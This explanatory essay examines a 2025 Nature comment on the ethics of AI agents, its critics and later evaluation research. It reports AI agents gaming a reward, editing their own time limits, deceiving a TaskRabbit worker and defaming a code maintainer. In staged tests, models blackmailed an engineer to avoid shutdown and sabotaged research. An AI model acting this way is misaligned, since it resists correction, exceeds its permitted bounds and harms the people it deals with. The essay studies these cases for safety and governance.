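# "We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents": the 2025 Nature article by Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and Evans

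## What the article says and where it came from

*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025) is a three-page comment in the journal *Nature* by Iason Gabriel, Geoff Keeling, Arianna Manzini and James Evans. It discusses AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, such as shopping online or operating software for a user. The article argues that agents raise problems of safety, human attachment to machines and social coordination that developers cannot settle alone. It calls on scientists, scholars, engineers and policymakers to help, and closes with three steps towards keeping agents beneficial. It is an opinion piece with no experiments of its own, and much of its evidence consists of short cases from other people's work.

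*Nature* published the article online and in print in August 2025 (volume 644, pages 38–40), and the authors posted a preprint in September. The article calls for outsiders to help shape AI agents, and all four authors held posts at Google, which builds them. Gabriel and Manzini were research scientists at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory in London. Keeling worked in London on Google's separate Paradigms of Intelligence team. Evans was a visiting faculty member of that team in Chicago and a professor at the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute.

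### What counts as an agent

Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and Evans define an agent as something that can "perceive and act on an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way". Their first example is software that browses the web and buys things for a user, comparing prices, choosing items and completing the checkout. Their second is a robot with arms that can pick up objects, open doors or assemble parts without instructions for each step.

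The article cites *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for its definition of an agent, but the textbook's best-known definition is looser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, quote the 1995 edition, which defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, and this includes a thermostat. The words "goal-directed" and "autonomous" in the article's definition narrow the class to systems that work out at least some of their own steps towards an end. Most of the concerns the article raises stem from those two properties.

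Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction or control, and they grade it on a scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. They add three more dimensions (efficacy, goal complexity and generality) and profile four systems, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless car. They argue that a system that acts independently may need much more oversight than one that runs a fixed workflow. The *Nature* article doesn't grade agents this way, so its proposals apply to "agents" in general, from a shopping script to a system that runs its own experiments.

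Companies such as Salesforce and Nvidia were already offering agents for customer service when the article appeared. It cites a McKinsey forecast that generative AI could bring in $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year once agents are in wide use, and suggests that agents might speed up scientific discovery. Gabriel had earlier told Scientific American that handing over mundane tasks could give people more time for relationships, personal growth and informed decisions. But the article also raises the question of who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, which it introduces with a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada to a discount its chatbot had wrongly offered.

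### The 2024 report and four-party alignment

Much of the article condenses *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a 274-page report with 57 authors. Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling led the report; Evans is not among its authors. Time judged it perhaps the fullest treatment a leading AI company had yet produced of the limits on more autonomous systems. The report deals with AI assistants, meaning agents that people address in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user in line with that user's expectations. It defines an agent in almost the same words as the *Nature* article, but adds that calling an assistant an agent does not imply that it has beliefs or desires. The term is meant to distinguish assistants from tools such as calculators and translators, which work in a predetermined way.

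In AI research, alignment means making a system behave as it should, which leaves open whose standard applies. Earlier accounts mostly considered one machine and either one person or one group, and proposed that the system follow instructions, intentions or preferences. Gabriel and Keeling, who wrote the report's chapter on alignment, describe a "tetradic" relationship among four parties: the user, the developer, society at large and the AI agent itself. They consider an assistant aligned with its user when it benefits the user, when asked to, in the way the user expects. Such an assistant could still help its user harm other people, so its loyalty needs limits. Developers also have commercial aims that may diverge from what is good for users.

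On this view, an agent is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone.

In one example from the *Nature* article, a user tells an agent to "get me a better mobile phone contract". The agent fetches a list from a price-comparison website, selects the best option, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges for the cancellation fee to be paid from the user's bank account. The article's example ends there. As a hypothetical extension, suppose two contracts offer the same service for 24 months. One costs £18 a month, while the other costs £24 a month and earns the agent's developer a £40 commission.

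The agent most plainly fails the user if it picks the more expensive contract and conceals the commission, because the user then pays £144 extra so that the developer can earn £40. It might also cancel the old contract before the new one starts, which would leave the user without a phone and benefit nobody. The agent fails society if it gets a lower price by falsely claiming that the user is a student. It does so on a larger scale if millions of copies steer their users to whichever network pays commission, because networks would then compete to please the developer instead of the customer. An agent might also favour society too much over the user, for example by refusing every foreign-owned network on national security grounds, whatever the user wanted.

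The developer loses £40 if the agent chooses the cheaper contract, but Gabriel and Keeling would not necessarily call that misalignment. They discuss a system whose privacy protections please users but deprive the developer of valuable information, and they conclude that it might be aligned but commercially unviable. An agent fails its developer more seriously if it ignores a limit that the developer had good reason to set. For example, it might move money without a required confirmation and expose the company to a claim for the loss. The developer is one of the four parties, but its wish for revenue gives the agent no good reason to choose the more expensive contract. The agent's own goals carry no moral weight, given the report's assumption that assistants of this kind lack moral standing.

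Much depends on the word "disproportionately", which doesn't specify how much extra the user could fairly pay if the more expensive contract had slightly better coverage and the agent disclosed the commission. Gabriel and Keeling argue that the standard should come from principles a society reaches through fair deliberation. Until that deliberation takes place, the phone agent has no figure to work with. Gabriel (2025) defended the same view in *A Matter of Principle*, a talk given in January of that year, and criticised two popular targets for alignment, human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless". Gabriel argued that both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and too little weight to the need to justify the system's conduct to those people.

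The *Nature* article condenses the whole scheme into one sentence: besides doing what users and developers intend, an agent should serve the user's well-being and respect society's norms. It omits the list of ways to fail and the question of who sets the standard.

### The safety argument

The article's longest section is about safety, and it begins with systems that pursue a goal too literally or in a way nobody expected. In its first example, an AI agent trained on the boat-racing computer game Coast Runners earned higher scores by repeatedly crashing into objects worth points than by finishing the race.

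This matches the original account, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Their agent learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error), with the game's score as its reward. It settled in an isolated lagoon, turning in a wide circle and knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The *Nature* article omits that the game gives no direct reward for progress around the course; Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent therefore maximised the quantity its developers had chosen and did not misread an instruction to finish, because its reward contained none. Gabriel and colleagues had classed the case in 2024 as specification gaming, in which a system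 exploits a loophole in its stated objective.

The second case is hypothetical. A lawyer tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and the assistant causes a privacy breach because it misses a restriction it should have picked up, that only the in-house team should see the brief. It does not exploit a loophole or a score.

Gabriel and his co-authors see a trade-off here. An assistant that asks too little before acting will make serious mistakes, and one that asks too much is no longer convenient. In the 2024 report's example of a middle course, an assistant booking a restaurant asks about cuisine, place and time, checks the user's calendar, and offers options before it submits the booking. "We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents" proposes that agents check in with the user before high-stakes decisions, that developers keep logs of what agents do, and that people have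 some means of redress when things go wrong.

The article does not explain how an agent should recognise high stakes. One simple rule would be to ask the user whenever the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the inconvenience of interrupting them. That rule would fail in the case of the lawyer's brief, because an assistant that had missed the restriction would put the chance of a mistake near zero and send the brief without asking.

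Gabriel and colleagues worry more about agents that can write code and so alter the environment in which they work. They cite an AI research assistant with a fixed time limit that, they say, tried to rewrite the code to "remove the time limit altogether" instead of getting on with the job. Their source is *The AI Scientist* (Lu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes up the results as papers. Lu and colleagues, however, write that when experiments overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it could have tried to make the experiments run faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such episodes, reproduces one of these edits, which changed the limit from two hours to four, apparently to let the experiment finish.

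The error makes the episode sound more drastic than it was, though the danger is similar either way, since the system could rewrite a restriction on its own work. In the original paper, Lu and colleagues describe "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning they had done little to isolate the system's code from the machine on which it ran. In one run the system kept relaunching itself until the number of processes grew out of control and a person had to intervene. In another it filled nearly a terabyte of storage with saved copies of its work. The researchers recommended strict isolation, restricted internet access and limits on storage. Gabriel and colleagues present the time-limit case as a result of poorly defined goals, and in a sense it was, because nobody had told the system to leave the limit alone. But the limit itself was clear, and nothing enforced it.

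The authors also warn, without giving an example, that agents might even deceive the coders who run experiments with them. Gabriel and colleagues had described a related case in 2024. Testers prompted GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to get a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from machines. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The model deceived an outsider in a staged test, so the case only partly supports the warning.

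The first remedy is preference-based fine-tuning, which further trains a model on people's judgements of which of its responses are better. In a common version, a second model is trained on these judgements to predict what people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Clark and Amodei had suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going round in circles. But a learned reward can also mislead. Dharna and colleagues retell how researchers at OpenAI accidentally over-trained a language model against a learned measure of positive sentiment, until every story they tried ended up at a wedding party.

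Two of the article's claims are also in some tension. It recommends training on preferences to give people what they actually want, but a page later it calls it inadequate for agents to aim at short-term, possibly sycophantic satisfaction of preferences. Both claims can be true, because preference data may help an agent understand an unclear request and still leave it too eager to please.

They see some promise in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, which might expose deception as it happens and let developers neutralise the "bad circuits" behind it. The 2024 report is more cautious. It notes that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to divide a model into meaningful parts. The last technical remedy is the guard rail, a built-in limit that stops a problematic series of actions.

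People may also use agents to do harm deliberately. The authors warn that agents able to write and run code could carry out cyberattacks and phishing on a large scale, and that models that handle sound and video could impersonate someone with a cloned voice or a fake recording. In such cases the agent may be doing exactly what its user intends. Making it more obedient would increase the harm, so alignment has to account for the claims of society too.

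Gabriel and his colleagues propose, as a "plausible starting point for oversight", that an agent should not be allowed to do anything that would be illegal for its human user to do. The rule draws on existing law and stops people from escaping that law by delegating to an agent. It also makes the agent's permissions depend on who the user is. A doctor may lawfully prescribe a drug and a patient may not, so an agent would need to know whom it was serving and which country's law applied.

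Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and Evans accept that the law will sometimes be silent or ambiguous. Their example is an anxious user who reports troubling symptoms. General health resources would help, but tailored advice on diagnosis or treatment could do harm, because the system lacks the subtle signals a human clinician can pick up. They want developers, users, policymakers and ethicists to work together on updated regulation for such cases. The rule is also better suited to malicious users than to agents that pursue their goals badly. It would have done little about the boat or the research assistant, because circling a lagoon and editing a timeout are not crimes.

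### The three steps

After a section on emotional attachment, which sets standards for relationships with agents and draws on the companion chatbot Replika and a story by Ted Chiang, the article turns to what should happen next. Its first recommendation is that developers evaluate agents with tests that resemble real use. The norm is the static benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, which could not show that a year of using an assistant had made someone dependent on it. The recommended tests include sandbox trials, red-teaming (structured attempts to make a system misbehave) and studies that follow people over time, including randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to conditions by chance. Gabriel and colleagues had given the reason in 2024, when they wrote that existing methods focus on the model alone and tend to miss what happens between the model and its users,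 or in the society around them.

The second step concerns control. If agents are to take consequential actions, people's ability to understand, explain and verify their behaviour must keep pace with their capabilities. At a minimum, the article says, developers should design guard rails and authorisation protocols that limit malicious use, and should release agents in stages to contain the risks. It suggests secure permission systems and programmes in which trusted testers look for weaknesses under real conditions. For the phone errand, a permission system might let the agent compare contracts freely but require the user's approval before it signed one or accessed the bank account. Taken literally, "keep pace" implies that developers should withhold capabilities whenever understanding falls behind. The article does not draw that conclusion or offer a way to measure the gap.

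In the third step, Gabriel and colleagues move from single agents to multi-agent systems, in which many agents act on one another as well as on people. They say developers and policymakers should support technical standards that let different agents work together, and perhaps "regulatory agents" that monitor other agents in use. They also call for industry-wide systems to report incidents, share lessons from failures and certify agents as safe before deployment.

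That is nearly all the article says about how agents deal with one another, although Gabriel and his co-authors promise early on to cover interactions "among agents themselves". Their earlier work covers the subject more fully. In *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, a short summary of the long report, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) imagine thousands of assistants crashing a system by trying to book the same service at the same time. Each assistant does what its user wants, so making any one of them more faithful to its user would not prevent the harm, which comes from their number. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add harmful competition and collusion between agents to the dangers. The *Nature* article proposes its instruments without this explanation of the problem.

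The authors never define the "new ethics" of the title, and the phrase does not recur in the text. Their stated aim is for researchers and policymakers to engage more with the implications of a world full of agents. They use familiar moral ideas, such as autonomy, care and human flourishing. Their four-party account of alignment has the best claim to be new, but they had already set it out in 2024 and barely use it here. The article reads as an agenda for research and governance. Its first two steps are for developers, the third is for developers and policymakers, and none of them depends on a new moral theory.

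## The main objections and the replies to them

The *Nature* article has drawn little direct argument. No formal reply seems to have appeared, though the Living Library, an online digest, reprinted an extract. Scholars have engaged more with the authors' 2024 work. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (2025), for example, cites both the long report and a paper by Manzini, Keeling, Gabriel and others on when a relationship with an assistant is appropriate. The critics below mostly respond to that earlier work or to the general position, and some wrote before the article appeared in August 2025.

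### Whether existing law is enough

One objection is that the title's call for a new ethics makes an old problem look unsolved, because courts already know what to do when a company gives the public a faulty machine and someone loses money. The article's own legal example supports this objection rather well.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two one-way flights between Vancouver and Toronto at full price and applied for the refund within a week, but Air Canada refused. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

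The dispute went to a small-claims body in British Columbia. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation, using a test from a 1993 Canadian precedent. A claimant must show that the other side owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found all five and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (Rivers seems to have made two slips of $10 in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour.)

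The *Nature* article describes this a little differently, saying that the chatbot offered a discount and the tribunal held the airline to the promise. Rivers compensated Moffatt for relying on bad information rather than enforcing a promise, though the sum came to roughly what the refund would have been.

Air Canada did make an argument that would have needed a new rule. It said it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers rejected the argument in one paragraph, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

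Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much the *Moffatt* ruling proves. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an "incremental development" of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in a mailing-list email titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, and expected many more like it. The case also may not concern an AI agent, because the chatbot gave information but took no action for anyone, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked.

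*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, mainly objects that developers, hosts and providers each control part of an agent, so it is hard to say whom the agent serves and who is responsible for what it does. Suppose an assistant cancels a user's old phone contract before the new one starts. One company may have trained the model, another may run it on its servers, and a third may have built the tool that sent the cancellation. The chatbot case was easier partly because one company ran the website, supplied the chatbot and sold the ticket.

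The title of Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* (2025) plays on the law of agency, under which an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The principal is liable for what the agent does within its authority. The agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and the principal can sue if it fails to provide them. The principal's liability carries over to software fairly easily, but the agent's duties do not, because software has no money and cannot be sued. *Agents without Agency* cites legal scholars who think vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrongs, still works when the AI agent is "inherently insolvent", because the court can hold whoever is behind the software liable. If three companies are behind it, however, someone still has to decide which of them is liable.

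Negligence law might also leave some people uncompensated, because a developer that had tested its agent thoroughly could meet the standard of reasonable care even if a stranger lost money because of the agent. Rivers never had to say what reasonable care for a chatbot would involve, because Air Canada offered so little evidence. Legislators could cover such losses with strict liability or compulsory insurance, but AIhub reports that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

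All of this is a case for new law, but it doesn't obviously require new ethics. Hahn, Tretter and Dabrock (2026), in *Ethical perspectives on AI Agents and Agentic AI*, reach a similar position by a different method, wide reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles, judgements about cases and background theories until they fit together. They examine agents under headings that AI ethicists have used for years: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and accountability, and privacy. The three aspects they say matter more with agents than with earlier AI are all differences of degree: the breadth of what agents can do, their greater effect on human autonomy, and a deeper entanglement of people with technology.

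Gabriel and his co-authors could concede nearly all of this and give up little except the title's claim that we need a new ethics. They already rely on existing law for their legality rule, and they want that law updated where it falls short.

### Whether the word "agent" misleads

Other critics object to the vocabulary. Mühlhoff's *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025) also begins by declaring that "we need a new ethics", but Mühlhoff wants ethicists to stop describing AI systems as autonomous agents, because the phrase leads readers to picture creatures that have joined human society. On this view, an AI system is an arrangement of companies, data, labour and users' habits, and the useful questions are who gains from it and whom it exploits. Value alignment is then something to demand, through regulation, of the companies that build and deploy AI.

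In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, a keynote to a conference on autonomous agents, Bryson (2026) defines an agent as anything that brings about change, as a chemical agent does. Calling an AI system an agent therefore implies little about it. A moral agent is one that a society holds responsible, and Bryson argues that responsibility exists only between peers. On this view, AI systems are corporate products rather than peers, and people often use them to blur accountability, though they need not. Bryson also mentions a pilot study of a humanoid robot, in which people who got a clearer view of its workings understood it better and thought it less autonomous. If that result holds up, part of the impression of autonomy comes from not seeing how the machine works.

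Timaite and Castelle make this objection most forcefully, and they name the 2024 work of Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling among their targets. They argue that agency is a status people ascribe to one another, making one another answerable, rather than a property that a model can have more or less of. To test whether an AI system has this status, they suggest asking whether a user would blame or praise it for its results, given that current models do not go on learning from either. Another test is whether its explanation of a past action would count as answering for that action, when such explanations may have little to do with what produced it. If these questions sound absurd, they think, talk of agency is premature. They also worry about "agency washing", in which companies escape liability because the law has made their AI agents legal persons.

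The International Tin Council is a rough precedent for that danger. It was an intergovernmental body with its own legal personality, and when the price of tin collapsed, it could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states and lost, because their contracts were with the Council rather than the states.

Adam Schiavi, an intensive-care doctor and part-time bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, calls the same escape "responsibility laundering" in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026). The essay begins with Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib and who rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then researched him and published a blog post that portrayed the rejection as prejudice. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that it had acted on its own with little oversight.

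Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and Evans do not propose legal personhood, and in their 2024 report they denied that calling an assistant an agent implies beliefs or desires. They use the word "agent" to describe what a system does. The Matplotlib case suggests why they need such a word. If the owner's account is true, nobody told the agent to write the post, and a description that mentioned only the owner and the software company would leave out how the harm came about. But the owner's account is also exactly the excuse that Schiavi warns about.

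The article is not always careful in how it describes agents. It says that Air Canada's chatbot "mistakenly decided" to offer the fare. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* objects to this use of "decided" because it makes responsibility look less certain than saying that a company configured and tested a product. The four-party account of alignment has a similar weakness, since it counts the agent as a party but gives the agent's interests no weight.

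Schiavi's proposals are also more specific than the article's. Every agent would have a written limit on what it may do, to whom and with what data. A publicly named person would authorise that limit, remain answerable even if the agent exceeded it, and have an absolute right to switch the agent off. Gabriel and his co-authors ask for logs of what agents do and a means of redress. A log would have recorded how the post about Shambaugh came to be written, but Shambaugh might still not have known whose agent it was. The critics of the word "agent" have identified a safeguard that the article should have included, and could include without changing its definition.

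### Whether to build the most autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, accept the vocabulary but think that work like the article's recommends too little. All four authors work at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. They sort systems into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. The last column below applies each level to the *Nature* article's phone errand, which Mitchell and colleagues do not discuss.

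| Level | What the model controls | The phone errand |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing; the program just displays the output | Summarises a list of contracts |
| Router | Which of the developer's fixed paths the program takes | Sends the request to the "compare" or the "cancel" routine |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Picks a comparison site and fills in the search |
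| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Compares, switches and cancels in sequence |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own program for a network that no existing tool supports |

To link autonomy to risk, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and grouped them under 14 values. They then examined how handing over more control affects each value. Some effects are good, since a more autonomous assistant needs less guidance and can help with more tasks. Others are bad and build up as autonomy increases. Accuracy is one example. At a low level of autonomy, a model that gets a fact wrong may choose the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, the mistake also affects later steps, and in a fully autonomous agent, nothing limits its consequences.

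Mitchell and colleagues oppose the top level of autonomy mainly on grounds of security and safety. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes and runs its own code can keep creating processes that developers did not foresee and their safeguards do not cover, which can open a security breach. Actions that look safe one by one may also combine into something harmful. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and it took people checking one warning system against another to discover the error.

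They consider the case for building fully autonomous agents, including the hope that artificial general intelligence (AI with human-like breadth) would help with climate change and hunger. They reply that people should keep some control over such a system too, and they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy.

That last claim is hard to accept, because running the code they write is much of what makes coding agents useful. The proposal is also ambiguous. In their introduction, Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as systems that write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels omits that qualification. Under the table's definition, the ban would cover any coding assistant that runs the code it writes. Under the introduction's narrower definition, it would cover only systems that can get past the limits people set. Gabriel and colleagues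 might not object much to that, since they also want agents confined by guard rails and permissions.

The narrower version is still demanding, as the time limit in *The AI Scientist* shows, because a limit that a system can edit does not constrain it in practice. Mitchell and colleagues would presumably say that nobody should have built the system without firmer limits.

Gabriel could answer that autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger, which is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on three other dimensions. Mitchell and colleagues partly concede this when they warn that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. Such an agent would need only a payment tool, without writing any new code, and it could do more damage than a code-writing agent confined to a test environment. Mitchell and colleagues also did not measure harm at any level of their scale, so the scale is based on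 reasoning about how systems work and does not show how often they fail.

Even so, the critics have asked whether there are kinds of agent that developers should not build, and Gabriel and his co-authors avoid that question. They say what should accompany the spread of agents, but they never name a kind that should be left unbuilt.

### Ethics from inside the industry

People who write about the ethics of a technology before it arrives are often accused of lending credence to marketing, because warning that agents will soon be powerful means agreeing, on that point, with the companies selling them. Seth Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out this complaint along with several others. Ethicists who look ahead may neglect present harms, and their predictions are often wrong. They may also assume that a technology's design determines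 its effects, as people did when they predicted that recommendation algorithms would inevitably trap everyone in echo chambers.

Lazar nevertheless defends the practice if writers stay within a "technological horizon", meaning futures that plausibly extend today's systems and institutions, and make only conditional claims about them. They might say, for example, that a certain hazard becomes more likely if agents gain a certain ability in an economy like the present one. His best example is discrimination by machine-learning systems. It has done less harm so far than the early literature might have led people to fear, and he credits this partly to the researchers who gave the warnings, because they also proposed remedies and argued against deploying the worst systems. He thinks AI suits such work better than cloning or nanotechnology did, because designers can build ethical conclusions into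 the product.

Much of the article does well by this standard. The lawyer's brief and the phone errand are small extensions of existing software, and each identifies a hazard that designers could address. The McKinsey forecast of trillions of dollars a year does less well, because it is conditional on agents being widely deployed, but readers remember the number. Lazar says that conditional projections "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype", but this seems hasty, because other people can repeat the projection and drop the condition. Something like this has already happened to Gabriel. Scientific American quoted his remarks on the benefits of agents to illustrate "big tech's sales pitch".

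The charge is more serious because the authors hold posts at Google. The article's preprint lists these posts but has no separate statement of competing interests. The authors may have believed everything they wrote, since an employer's interest may show more in which questions go unasked. Mühlhoff uses the term "ethics washing" for the general pattern in which companies pay philosophers for guidelines and white papers that distract from whether the public wants the technology on its present terms.

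The article omits subjects on which Google has most to lose, though three pages cannot cover everything. Lazar expects agents to strengthen the large platform companies, and Mitchell and colleagues expect job losses when agents replace employees. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* mentions neither. It asks for industry-wide systems to certify agents before deployment, but doesn't say who would certify them or what would happen to an agent that failed. It also proposes no liability rule and no outside body with the power to stop a release.

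Other passages are harder to explain by self-interest. Gabriel and his co-authors want developers to let users take their data elsewhere, which makes it easier to leave. They also want developers to acknowledge a duty of care to people who invest emotionally or financially in AI companions, and to run long studies that could turn up unwelcome results. They admit that developers and users may want different things. Working inside the company also brings influence. Time reported that the 2024 report would affect how Google designs its AI systems and the rules that govern them, but outsiders can't easily check how much it did. The conflict of interest is a reason to look elsewhere for the case for stronger regulation, but not to reject what the article asks for.

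### Where the sides part

The first disagreement is over whether agency changes the moral problem or only its scale. Brokers have long faced the same conflict of interest as an agent that must choose between its user's savings and its developer's commission, and the law has rules for it. But a dishonest broker can steer only so many clients, while one change to a widely used model could steer millions of people on the same day. This supports the view that the difference is one of scale, though a difference that large may require institutions that brokers never needed.

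People also disagree about how far to rely on developers' safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that guard rails can restrain an agent that writes its own code. Mühlhoff questions whether companies want limits that cost them money. Better engineering could resolve the first doubt without resolving the second. Bryson adds that ordinary users already give passwords and credit cards to systems that no one has validated.

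The last dispute is whether a bond with an agent can be good for someone. Gabriel and his co-authors think it can, if it benefits the user, respects autonomy, shows appropriate care and supports the user's long-term flourishing. They also see a risk that attachment will deepen if agents can buy their users presents and be "present" at graduations through smart glasses. Timaite and Castelle ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect it to reciprocate as a person would, and they take the oddness of the question as a sign that no social relationship exists. Bryson, similarly, reserves trust for peers, while Gabriel and his co-authors want agents that people can properly trust. Mitchell and colleagues take a middle position, listing companionship as a possible benefit that researchers are still studying and dependence as one of its risks. Studies of users can show whether such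 a bond leaves people better or worse off, but not whether it is a real relationship.

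## Can AI agents be kept within bounds?

The dispute over developers' safeguards is the easiest of these to test, because companies and researchers have now tried much of what the *Nature* article recommended. Agents have also become far more capable since August 2025, so they can do more damage when a safeguard fails.

### Tests of ability and tests of safety

The article's first step calls for tests that resemble real use, and the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a good example. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took them about 29 hours on average. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its finished work with the freelancer's. Its score is the share of projects on which the judges think a reasonable client would find its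 work at least as good.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These scores measure ability. The judges see the finished work but not how the agent produced it, so an agent that took a floor plan from someone else's server could still pass. Higher scores also give clients a reason to give agents more work, which makes the lack of information about how agents behave matter more.

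Developers publish much less about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, using public documents and correspondence with developers. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a published safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute, because many failures come from the tools, memory and planning that developers add to it. Manus, which had led the Remote Labor Index, tied for last place on safety disclosure, with information in one of eight categories.

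A company that published no test results may still have run tests. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, had an outside firm try to break into its system, but published neither the methods nor the results. Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, and only four developers sent substantive comments.

The Index also covers some of the smaller safeguards in the article, such as action logs and check-ins before high-stakes decisions. Ten agents showed users a detailed record of their actions. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run on their own had none. Some browser agents asked for approval before payments or logins, but Perplexity's Comet, once given a task, went ahead without asking. Whether an agent would check with its user before signing a new phone contract therefore depends on the product.

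The evidence supports the article's criticism of how agents are evaluated. Developers have adopted realistic tests of what agents can do, but most have published little about how agents behave during the tasks. A version of the Remote Labor Index that also recorded when agents exceeded their instructions would come much closer to what Gabriel and his coauthors wanted.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

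Gabriel and his co-authors hoped that preference-based fine-tuning would make agents follow a user's intent even when instructions were complex or incomplete. For this to work, agents must carry good behaviour over from training examples to situations the training never covered. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes failed to do this. In fictional scenarios, some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

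Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly blame a gap in training. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, using people's preferences as the guide, nearly all the safety data was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools. This had been enough for chatbots but not for agents.

The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three staged situations designed to elicit blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime.

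| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

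Surprisingly, some 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in situations very like the test made only a small difference (second row). Choosing examples with the preference model, the system that predicts which answers people will favour, worked even less well. The researchers think the preference model was bad at identifying proper conduct in such settings.

The advice in the last row came from ordinary conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI had no action to take. Training on it matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot, and the rate rose to 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. In a separate experiment, training on documents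 about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues also show that training can make a test unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios like those in the evaluation, where it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. The researchers worked mostly with Anthropic's smaller models, and they admit that they can't fully explain why some of the methods work.

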